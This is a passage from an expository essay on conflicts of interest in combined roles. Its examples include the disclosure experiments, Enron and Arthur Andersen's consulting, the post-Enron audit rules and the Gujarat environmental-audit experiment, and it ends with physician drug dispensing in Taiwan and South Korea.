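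The $3 reward was small, and the participants in these simulated company sales had no licence to lose. Still, the fixed-fee results suggest that changing how people are paid may not be enough to deal with conflicts. A salary stops the benefits officer from chasing bonuses, but a fixed fee didn't stop these agents from believing their own side. Penalties have a similar weakness, since someone who thinks her verdict is fair sees nothing to correct.

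### When disclosure makes advice worse

Telling people about a conflict costs much less than separating the roles. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure works, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value to estimators. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. For half of this second group, a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator about the adviser's incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average.

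| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers suggested values that were $4 higher. Estimators discounted the advice more, but only by about $2.50. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, because people had tended to undervalue the jars, but individual estimates were further off. Estimators also earned less, though this difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosure may worsen advice because some advisers exaggerate in expectation of a discount and some feel freer to mislead someone who has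 been warned.

The undervaluing made the first result hard to interpret, so the same researchers ran a second experiment with house prices, in which estimators had better information and kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 when this interest was not disclosed and $255,000 when it was.

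Later work supports the claim that disclosing a conflict of interest makes advice more biased better than it supports the claim that disclosure harms the people advised. In 2019 Sunita Sah, a researcher on professional advice, repeated the main house-price study from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing, but, as in the original study, there was little or no sign that the people they advised made higher or less accurate estimates. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports other experiments in which disclosure could reduce bias as well as increase it. Disclosure reminds advisers of the norms around them, so it reduces bias where they think clients should come first and increases it where they think everyone looks after themselves.

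Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that the favourable experiments mostly measured lying. In several of them, advisers knew that their advice was wrong, and in some the person they advised could find out or punish them. A doctor who sincerely thinks a sponsor's drug is best isn't lying. Cain worked on the original study, so he isn't neutral, but the auditing experiments above give the point some support.

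People told of an adviser's conflict of interest discount the advice more if they also learn that the law requires the disclosure, according to *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015). Otherwise they may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. But even distrust may not protect them. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which disclosure could lower trust in advice while raising the pressure to follow it, because refusing looked like denying the adviser a benefit. The pressure eases when people can turn the advice down in private.

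### Judges who also prosecute

Courts have long held that nobody may judge their own case. In Dr Bonham's Case (1610), the English judge Edward Coke objected that the London College of Physicians could fine unlicensed doctors and keep half the money. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a village mayor who was paid $12 for the case and would have received nothing if he had acquitted. In both cases, whoever judged the defendant earned more by finding against him, and a fixed salary would have removed that incentive.

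An official who both prosecutes and judges can have reason to favour conviction even if she is paid a salary. She may build her career on convictions, which anyone can count, while few people can tell whether her acquittals were right. She also has a reason to overlook evidence for the defence, because it undoes her own work on the charge. And after months of arguing that someone is guilty, she may no longer be able to weigh the case afresh, however hard she tries. Common-law trials avoid this by giving each side an advocate and leaving the verdict to someone else. They also limit the damage from hidden evidence through rules such as the American requirement that prosecutors hand over important evidence that favours the defendant.

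Government agencies are harder to divide, since many of them investigate companies, bring charges and decide the cases. Section 554(d) of the US Administrative Procedure Act separates these roles among an agency's employees. Someone who has investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide it or a factually related one, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The official who presides over the hearing may not work under the investigators or prosecutors. The section exempts the heads of the agency, who can vote to bring a charge and later rule on it.

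The Supreme Court accepted a similar combination in Withrow v. Larkin (1975). Wisconsin's medical board had investigated a doctor and then planned to hold a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. He argued that the same people couldn't fairly do both. The court unanimously disagreed. It presumed the board members were honest and pointed out that judges routinely approve arrest warrants and then preside over the trials. It reasoned that finding enough evidence for a hearing doesn't commit anyone to the final answer. A challenger would have to show an intolerable risk of bias under "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness".

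By that test, the presumption of honesty proves less than the court thought, since the agents in the experiments were probably honest too. But the agents had taken a side before giving their private valuations, whereas a board that investigates a complaint needn't want it to succeed. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against letting prosecutors judge than against letting investigators judge. The court's other decisions fit this distinction fairly well. In Williams v. Pennsylvania (2016), it ruled that a state's chief justice should not have sat in a death-penalty case in which he had approved the request for a death sentence as district attorney almost thirty years earlier.

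### Doctors who need the organs

The rule that doctors who declare a patient dead can't take part in transplanting that patient's organs protects against much the same problem. The American version also covers the doctor who attends the donor at death. It appears in the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law that states have adopted in various forms.

Transplants and the patients they save are easy to count, but the care given to a patient who dies anyway is very hard to measure. A doctor responsible for both the donor and the recipients might gradually give the donor less attention, even on a fixed salary, because success with recipients brings recognition. For this kind of job, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies forbidding the second activity, here transplanting organs, however valuable it is.

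Sincere bias seems most dangerous when doctors decide whether to stop treatment, before death is declared. Doctors determine death by set tests, which leave limited room for wishful thinking, but deciding that further treatment is futile takes more judgment. A transplant surgeon whose own patient is dying might sincerely find the donor's scans more hopeless than a colleague would. That is a reason for rules to keep the transplant team out of the decision to withdraw treatment as well as the declaration of death, although no experiment described here tested doctors deciding whether to withdraw treatment.

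### What combining roles can save

Someone who does both jobs learns once what two people would each have to learn. A benefits officer who has read a claimant's file to look for overpayments can check for underpayments in a few extra minutes, while a second officer would have to read the file first. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that rewarding a measured task becomes more attractive when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. In that case, combining the tasks may do little harm even if the measured one earns a bonus. Audit firms and dispensing doctors make similar claims for combining their own tasks.

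Separation can also require more experts than are available. A state medical board has few specialists to draw on, and a separate panel for every hearing would need a second set. A small hospital may have only one intensive-care doctor on duty at night. The extra experts are easier to justify where a mistake is irreversible, as it is for an organ donor, than where an appeal can change the decision.

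One person can sometimes gather the evidence for both sides while someone else decides the verdict. In the most serious French criminal cases, an investigating judge has to look for evidence both for and against the suspect. Her salary doesn't depend on the outcome, so she doesn't directly lose money when the evidence on the two sides cancels out, and she has less reason than an advocate to hide what she finds. She may still become attached to her first theory of the crime, and French law doesn't let her judge the case at trial.

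## Auditors who also sold consulting: Enron, Andersen and the evidence

A company's outside auditor should follow the evidence wherever it leads, but the company chooses and pays the auditor and may also buy other services from the same firm. American accounting firms were installing cost systems in factories in the 1910s, according to *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality* (Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2013). By 1969, non-audit services made up about a quarter of the business at Arthur Andersen, one of the largest audit firms.

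The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, voiced concern in 1957 about auditors selling consulting. In 1978 it made companies disclose how much non-audit work they bought from their auditors. Andersen's chairman, Harvey Kapnick, expected the SEC to force the big firms to split, and in 1979 he proposed that Andersen split voluntarily. The resulting row drove him into early retirement within weeks. The SEC dropped the disclosure rule in 1982.

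Selling consulting to an audit client can improve the audit or compromise it. If an audit firm designs a company's stock-control system, its auditors know where the figures are likely to go wrong, which a rival's auditors would have to find out. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, call this a knowledge spillover. But if the system is faulty, the auditors have to report a colleague's mistake. If they upset the managers, their firm may lose the next consulting contract as well as the audit. Managers can also drop a consultant quietly, whereas sacking an auditor makes investors ask why.

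### The ban the SEC couldn't get in 2000

By 2000 the SEC wanted the five largest audit firms to give up consulting. Palmrose and Saul, who opposed this, recount the effort in *The Push for Auditor Independence* (2001). Both had served on an audit-quality panel under the profession's own oversight board, and Palmrose held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the five firms.

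Some of the firms refused to split off their consulting businesses. In June 2000 the SEC proposed a rule that would have stopped auditors from designing their clients' financial information systems or taking over their internal audits, among other services. Audit firms, many of their clients and some members of Congress objected, and opponents threatened to sue. The final rule, adopted that November, allowed both services under certain conditions and brought back disclosure of fees.

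The SEC's main difficulty was that it had no evidence of harm. It conceded this, but replied that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". The panel had examined a large sample of audits and found none that consulting had damaged. In about a quarter of the cases where the audit firm also did consulting, the panel thought the consulting had made the audit more effective. These findings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the SEC was worried about close calls that an auditor settles in the client's favour, and those are hard to detect later from the audit file.

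The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* delayed even its weakened limits on internal audit work until August 2002, eight months after Enron went bankrupt.

### What Andersen did at Enron

Enron traded gas and electricity. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Since the mid-1990s Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal auditing. An internal auditor tests a company's controls for its managers and directors, and the outside auditor then decides how far to rely on those controls, so Andersen was partly judging its own work.

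Enron did many of its deals with partnerships that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had helped set up. By treating the partnerships as independent, Enron could keep their debts off its books and report profits on what it sold them. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) sets out what happened next. On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day. On 23 October Andersen's Enron team began destroying documents on a large scale, and it stopped only on 9 November, after the SEC had served a subpoena. Senator Carl Levin said in his opening statement to a hearing, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), that Enron, the seventh-largest corporation in America, collapsed on 2 December.

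An inquiry for Enron's board concluded that Andersen had probably failed in its professional duties and had not told the board about concerns over controls on the partnership deals. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the inquiry also cited $5.7 million in fees connected with the partnerships. Andersen dismissed the inquiry as a "self-review" by a board trying to shift the blame.

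A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. A firm with a felony conviction could not audit public companies unless the SEC made an exception, and clients had started leaving before the trial. Andersen closed its public audit practice at the end of August, and its American workforce fell from 28,000 to under 3,000. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The case was about the shredding, so it did not settle whether consulting had corrupted the audits.

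### Was consulting the cause?

Congress acted before anyone had determined whether Andersen's extensive consulting had compromised its independence. The Congressional Research Service (2002) still listed this as an important question in a report dated 12 July 2002, less than three weeks before the new law.

The fees don't settle the question either, because Andersen stood to lose nearly as much in audit fees ($25 million) as in fees for its other Enron work ($27 million). If the larger sum could tempt it to approve bad accounts, so could the smaller, and a ban on consulting would have left that temptation in place.

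Enron's mix of fees wasn't unusual either. Bush (2005), in *Independence*, collected the fees that Fortune 500 companies paid their auditors for 2001. Audit fees averaged 36% of the total at Andersen's 86 clients and a similar 40% at 352 companies with other auditors. At Enron in 2000, audit fees were about 48% of the total, so by this measure Andersen depended less on non-audit work there than at its average large client. The categories were crude, since "other" fees could include work closely tied to the audit, but most of these companies didn't collapse.

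The case against particular services is stronger. The $5.7 million was small compared with the total, but it meant that Andersen was reviewing deals it had been paid to help with. Taking over the internal audit created a similar problem, and it also removed a group that might have disagreed with the outside auditors. In both cases, the problem would have remained even if Andersen had done the work for free.

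Andersen had also failed before. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. The SEC found that Andersen had knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports on the company from 1992 to 1997. Waste Management later corrected its past earnings by $1.43 billion. By the time the SEC announced its penalties, Andersen had already promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended over the case, and his new job included reducing the firm's exposure to lawsuits. The promotion suggests that Andersen may have had problems that no rule about consulting would have fixed.

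Enron is good evidence that an audit firm can fail while holding conflicting roles, but we can learn little from it about which conflict caused the harm. We can't tell from a single case what Andersen would have done if it had only been Enron's auditor.

### The rules after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002. Section 201 names eight kinds of service that a firm may not sell to a public company whose accounts it audits:

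- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or personnel functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit

A ninth item lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Act created to supervise auditors, add to the list. Other services, including most tax advice, need advance approval from the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. The Act would have stopped Andersen from running Enron's internal audit. It might not have stopped all the partnership work, because an auditor may still advise on how to account for a planned deal if the committee agrees.

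Two other rules limit close ties between auditors and their clients. The lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over after five years, where the profession's own rule had allowed seven. The second rule sets a cooling-off period: a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen about ten years earlier, so this rule wouldn't have applied to him. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* turned the Act's provisions into detailed regulations in 2003.

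The European Union acted later, after the 2008 financial crisis, and went further in some respects. The European Commission first proposed that the largest audit firms should sell no other services. As Quick and colleagues describe, the law that passed in 2014 instead bans some services and caps fees for the rest. The cap is 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years, so a company that pays €10 million a year for its audit can spend at most €7 million on other work from the same firm. Enron's non-audit fees in 2000 were 108% of its audit fee.

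Britain has since gone even further. Auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers can sell those clients little beyond legally required reports and work closely related to the audit. The regulator also told the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from their consulting practices by June 2024.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other services for audit clients | Eight kinds banned, the rest need approval | Listed kinds banned, the rest capped at 70% of audit fees | Legally required reports and audit-related work only |
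| Lead partner must change | After 5 years | After 7 years | After 5 years |
| Audit firm must change | No requirement | After 10 years, or longer if national law allows | After 10 years, or 20 with a competitive tender |

American rules have loosened slightly. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), in force since June 2021, narrowed some tests of independence to relationships more likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. The SEC said its staff kept seeing technical violations that took up audit committees' time without necessarily affecting anyone's judgment. The tests for non-audit services did not change, according to *SEC amends certain auditor independence requirements*, a note by the audit firm Grant Thornton.

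### What the fee studies found

The SEC failed to get most of the ban it sought in 2000, but the disclosure rule gave researchers the data that both sides had lacked. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) tested whether companies that bought relatively more non-audit work also manipulated their profits more.

Researchers cannot observe manipulation directly, so they used an indirect measure. A company's profit differs from its cash flow because accountants record sales before customers pay and estimate items such as bad debts. These adjustments are called accruals. A statistical model predicts how large they should be, given the company's sales and equipment, and researchers call the difference between actual and predicted accruals "discretionary". If accruals add $6 million to profit and the model predicts $5 million, managers may have used their discretion to add the extra $1 million.

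Frankel and colleagues found that companies had larger discretionary accruals, and were more likely to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts, when non-audit work made up more of their auditor's fees. The drafters of Sarbanes-Oxley relied on their paper, according to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a statistical summary of research on the subject.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) disputed this finding. They too found a link with the size of discretionary accruals in either direction, but not with accruals that raised profits, the kind a manager under pressure would want. Nor did they find a link with analysts' forecasts. They also objected to the fee ratio. A small client that pays $50,000 for its audit and $150,000 for other work has a ratio of 75%, compared with 52% for Enron, but no large firm would risk its reputation to keep $200,000 in fees.

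Other researchers looked for outcomes that depend less on a model. When an auditor doubts that a company will survive the coming year, it must say so in a going-concern opinion. Managers dread these opinions because lenders read them, so an auditor that had lost its independence ought to issue fewer. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign of this among financially distressed companies. Of the 19 such studies that Quick and colleagues list, ten found no effect, four found fewer warnings where non-audit fees were high, and five had mixed results. Finding no effect isn't conclusive, partly because few companies receive these opinions and partly because good consulting could rescue a company that would otherwise have needed a warning.

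Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied restatements, in which a company admits that its published accounts were wrong. Quick and colleagues regard these as one of the most direct signs of a bad audit. Restatements were less common where the auditor also sold tax advice and more common where it sold unspecified services. Designing information systems and doing internal audits, the two services the SEC had fought over in 2000, made no detectable difference. Only about 5% of companies bought systems work from their auditors in the late 1990s, however, so a modest effect would have been hard to see. Palmrose had criticized the SEC's rule, but the finding on unspecified services went against her position.

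The argument was partly political. Francis, an auditing researcher, wrote in 2004 that the accounting establishment had disliked the paper by Frankel and colleagues. He pointed out that leading journals seldom publish replications or null results but had published several on this subject.

#### How small is small?

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* combined 42 studies and found an average correlation of 0.02 between non-audit fees and worse reporting, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.011 for manipulated earnings, with a margin of error that included zero. It was highest, at 0.04, for studies of how far investors trusted the reported profits. When the analysis used total fees instead of the share from non-audit work, the correlation fell to 0.009 and could easily have been due to chance.

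A correlation of 0.02 can reflect a substantial increase in the risk of a rare event. Suppose half of all companies buy a lot of consulting from their auditors, and that this raises the chance of a disastrous audit from 1% to 1.5%. The correlation between consulting and disaster would be only about 0.02, even though consulting had made disasters 50% more common. The studies don't show that this is happening, and in the few that used restatements, the average correlation was slightly in the opposite direction. But the studies are much stronger evidence against widespread corruption than against an occasional disaster like Enron.

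Accounting professors David Larcker and Scott Richardson looked for problems concentrated in a minority of companies. They used more than 5,000 company-years of data from 2000 and 2001, according to Knowledge at Wharton, their university's business publication. Non-audit fees were associated with unusual accounting in 8.5% of cases, mostly small companies with few institutional shareholders and large insider holdings. In the other cases, auditors who depended heavily on a client seemed to be more careful with its accounts, perhaps because a scandal there would hurt them most. Larcker concluded that Sarbanes-Oxley was a blunt law that punished most firms for the faults of a few. Its defenders could reply that regulators can't easily tell in advance which clients belong to the 8.5%. Enron was large and had many institutional investors, so it wouldn't have looked like one of them.

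Koh and colleagues studied disclosures from 1978 to 1980, when any corrupting effect of consulting on auditors should have been visible because audit firms integrated the two services more closely and competed fiercely on price. Companies that bought more non-audit services, especially information systems, had better reporting on several measures. When the SEC stopped requiring these disclosures, share prices rose slightly if anything, and earnings quality didn't fall. These results fit the idea that knowledge spills over from consulting to auditing, but the companies that cared most about good accounts may also have been the ones that bought new systems.

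That problem affects nearly all of this research, because companies chose how much consulting to buy. Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022 and concluded that the studies don't clearly show harm to actual audit quality, but do show that investors and others trust an audit less when the auditor earns large non-audit fees. Tax advice seemed less troubling than other non-audit services.

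The bans may still have been justified despite these findings. Several of the American studies in the review linked non-audit services to worse reporting before Sarbanes-Oxley but found no effect afterwards. Once the law had banned the riskiest services, researchers could measure only the effect of those that remained. The loss of trust also matters in itself, since an audit is useful only if outsiders believe it.

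#### When consulting distracts the whole office

All these studies test whether a client's own consulting fees make its auditor more lenient. Consulting may also draw an office's attention away from all its audits, as the bonus drew the benefits officer's attention away from the underpaid claimants she dropped. *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* (Beardsley, 2020), from the University of Notre Dame, describes a test of this by Beardsley and two co-authors. Using 29,502 observations, they measured how much each local audit office earned from non-audit work for all its audit clients and counted those clients' restatements from 2005 to 2015.

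Restatements were more common among clients of offices with a strong emphasis on non-audit work, even clients that bought little consulting themselves. The harm appeared once non-audit fees reached about a quarter of what an office earned from its audit clients. But Quick and colleagues report that the same research found no effect on discretionary accruals or on meeting forecasts.

If the finding is right, the American and European rules address only part of the problem. An audit committee approves what its own company buys, and the European cap limits what each client spends. Neither rule deals with the possibility that the office's best people are busy with another client's merger. Britain's separation of audit and consulting practices comes closer to doing so.

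### Changing the auditor instead

Even an audit firm that sells nothing else has a financial reason to keep its client. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for its audit. The first year costs the auditor $1.4 million, because its staff have to learn the business, and each later year costs $900,000. The firm loses $400,000 in the first year and makes $100,000 a year after that, so it needs four more years to break even. Managers can threaten to take that income away by switching auditors. The economist Linda DeAngelo described this problem in 1981.

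If the law makes the company change firms after ten years, the threat weakens as the end approaches, and in the tenth year the auditor has no future fees to protect. The departing firm also knows that a competitor will soon review its work. But the new firm knows little about the company at first and may miss errors that the old one would have caught, and someone has to pay the $1.4 million again.

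*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) examined 128 studies from 2000 to 2022. Up to 2015, findings for and against mandatory rotation were roughly balanced. Since then, favourable findings have slightly outnumbered unfavourable ones in Europe, Australasia and the Middle East. Results vary with the country, the research method, and whether the law requires rotation of the firm or only the partner. Florio concluded that one rule won't suit every country.

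Governments have been just as divided. Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. South Korea introduced the requirement in 2006 and dropped it after 2010. Three former SEC chairmen supported it in the debate over Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress chose to require rotation of audit partners instead. When the American audit oversight board raised the idea again in 2011, it received 684 letters, most of them opposed. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid the board from imposing it.

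### An experiment with who pays the auditor

Rotation limits how long a client can reward a friendly auditor, but the client still picks the next one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that took that choice away from clients. The experiment covered environmental audits rather than company accounts, which had the advantage that someone could measure the pollution again.

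Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could lose their licence for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years running. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

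The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would come.
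- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at plants under the old system. The discrepancy was especially large for airborne particles, where auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit and the checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention.

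| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

In the second year, fifteen firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants where the central fund paid them than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors volunteering for the new system therefore doesn't explain the result. The difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, unlike the sincere bias in the experiments on auditors' judgment.

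About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution didn't change detectably. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. That makes sense because the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but did so or threatened to in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. The average reduction depends somewhat on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

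Duflo and colleagues roughly estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out part of the cost of reducing pollution.

#### Which part did the work?

Plants received the whole package or none of it, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The bonus for accuracy may have helped, because when it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed to the jump.

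The researchers also doubted that the parts would work separately. An auditor who was paid more but faced no checks could keep the extra money. If back-checks were the only change, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take proper samples. A government that copied only the cheapest part might therefore see little improvement.

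The experiment didn't test the effect of auditors also selling consulting. Auditors in both groups recommended ways for the plants to reduce pollution as part of the audit, and the experiment didn't vary what else they could sell. It changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone checked the auditor's work. The old system already capped how long an auditor could keep a client, yet most of its particle readings were suspiciously close to the pollution limit. Sarbanes-Oxley gave the choice of auditor to the audit committee instead of the managers, but the audited company still pays. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly.

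Applying the Gujarat system to company accounts would be harder. Learning a client's books takes much longer than sampling its waste water, so Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for several years at a time. Large audit firms also have more reputation to lose than a small laboratory in Surat, and that may already keep some of them honest. Back-checks work best on things two people can measure the same way. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a customer will ever pay its debts, and if the first is paid a bonus for matching the second's opinion, they could learn to guess what the second will say.

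## Doctors who also sell the drugs they prescribe

A doctor who sells drugs has a more direct conflict of interest than an auditor. The doctor immediately loses a sale by telling a patient to go home and rest, while an auditor who reports bad news may lose the next year's fees. The evidence on doctors is also better, because several governments have changed the rules on selling drugs in some cities before others, which lets researchers compare them. The audit research is harder to interpret because companies chose how much consulting to buy.

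The rule against both prescribing and selling drugs is nearly 800 years old. Frederick II, the Holy Roman Emperor, issued a law code for his kingdom of Sicily in 1231. Its medical provisions, some of which he added about ten years later, forbade physicians to keep an apothecary's shop or partner with an apothecary. They also limited what apothecaries could charge.

Most rich countries now bar doctors from dispensing drugs, except in special circumstances. Austria, Britain and the Netherlands allow it mainly where pharmacies are far away, and Japan and the United States allow it more widely. Doctors in Hong Kong and Malaysia have traditionally both prescribed and dispensed. Switzerland leaves the choice to its 26 cantons. Most German-speaking cantons allow dispensing, but doctors in the French- and Italian-speaking regions rarely do it.

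### How a prescription earns money

The price of a drug in Switzerland consists of a factory price, tax, and surcharges that go to the seller. *Anpassung Vertriebsanteil* (2024), a fact sheet from the Swiss public health office (BAG), describes the surcharges that applied until mid-2024. The seller received 12% of the factory price, plus a sum per pack that was higher for more expensive drugs. That sum was 4 francs for a pack with a factory price of 3.68 francs, and 8 francs for one at 5.84 francs.

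If two painkillers at those prices would suit a patient equally well, the doctor earns 4.44 francs from selling the cheaper one and 8.70 francs from the more expensive one. Before tax, the patient and insurer together pay 6.42 francs more for the more expensive drug, of which 4.26 francs goes to the doctor. She has to cover the cost of storing drugs out of what she earns, but the more expensive pack takes up no more shelf space.

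Discounts can have the same effect. In England, a dispensing practice can buy popular brands in bulk for less than the standard price. The National Health Service (NHS) pays the practice a rate based on the standard price, then takes back a percentage. If a practice gets 20% off and the NHS takes back 10%, the practice keeps 20p on a £2 pack and £2 on a £20 pack.

Swiss family doctors who dispense drugs earn an average of 28% of their income from the margins on them, according to an estimate cited in *Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* (Trottmann, Frueh and colleagues, 2016).

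### Taiwan's reform and its loophole

Before 1997, doctors in Taiwan prescribed drugs at about 97% of visits and usually sold the drugs themselves. By unofficial estimates, half of what they charged for drugs was profit. For most visits, the national insurer paid a flat daily sum for drugs and didn't ask which ones the patient had received.

The government began separating the roles in Taipei and Kaohsiung in March 1997, and in Chiayi and Taichung a year later. Hsinchu and Tainan, where drug spending had followed a similar trend, still had no such rule. Researchers used this staggered start as a natural experiment. They collected all of the roughly 55 million insurance claims for clinic visits in the six cities between December 1996 and June 1998, and compared the three months before each change with the three months after. In clinics that sent patients to outside pharmacies, drug spending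 per visit fell by $0.33 in the first two cities. It rose by $0.05 in the comparison cities over the same months, so the estimated effect was a fall of $0.38.

Across all clinics in the four cities, however, drug use barely changed. Doctors had protested against the reform and won the right to go on selling drugs at any clinic that hired a pharmacist. The doctor paid the pharmacist a salary and kept the profit from the drugs. Almost no clinic had employed a pharmacist before the reform, but more than 60% did afterwards, and the share was over 90% among clinics with at least 2,000 visits a month. Few of the smallest clinics hired one, presumably because they sold too little to cover the salary.

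| Change per visit, relative to the comparison cities | Taipei and Kaohsiung | Chiayi and Taichung |
|---|---|---|
| Drug spending, clinics without their own pharmacist | −$0.38 (12%) | −$1.21 (36%) |
| Drug spending, clinics with their own pharmacist | −$0.05 | +$0.04 |
| Total spending, clinics without their own pharmacist | +$0.55 | −$0.72 |

Only the two falls in the first row were statistically significant. Most of the saving came from doctors more often prescribing nothing. In clinics without a pharmacist, the share of visits that ended with no prescription rose from 5% to 21% in the first pair of cities and from 4% to 33% in the second.

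The on-site pharmacists formally separated prescribing from dispensing, but the doctor still earned more by prescribing more. That suggests the money drove prescribing, and that a second professional on the doctor's payroll did little to restrain it. Similarly, the finance director at Yale placed some of her fraudulent orders through her own staff.

Total spending didn't clearly fall even where drug spending did, because the government had paid higher fees to win the doctors' acceptance. It raised the consultation fee by about $0.80 a visit and doubled the dispensing fee, which now went to outside pharmacies. The researchers had expected doctors to make up their losses with extra tests or more frequent appointments, but found no sign of either.

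Clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though it is reassuring that their drug spending had moved in parallel before the reform. When the researchers looked only at busier clinics, the effect was about the same in the second pair of cities and half as large in the first. The saving may also have been shrinking. Over nine months in Taipei and Kaohsiung, it averaged $0.29 a visit instead of $0.38, and the researchers wondered whether doctors had started sending patients to particular pharmacies in return for a payment, which would give the doctors a stake in the sale again.

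On the other hand, the figures may understate the effect of a complete ban, because doctors could still sell drugs to children under three, people over 65 and patients with any of a long list of complaints. Even clinics without a pharmacist still dispensed drugs at half of all visits in the first pair of cities and a third in the second. The insurer's records didn't show whether the drugs that patients no longer received would have helped them.

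### South Korea's ban

Korean antibiotic prescribing gives a better idea of which drugs doctors stop prescribing when they no longer profit from them. Until July 2000, Korean doctors could dispense drugs and pharmacists could prescribe them. After that, doctors could no longer dispense to outpatients, and pharmacists could supply prescription drugs only on a doctor's order. The government had first discussed separating the two roles in 1963.

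Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so a doctor has little medical reason to give them for a purely viral illness. *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, a US government summary of research by Park, Soumerai and colleagues (2005), covers 50,999 episodes of illness at 1,372 clinics. After the ban, the share of patients with viral illnesses who were given antibiotics fell from 80.8% to 72.8%. For bacterial illnesses, where antibiotics often help, it fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%.

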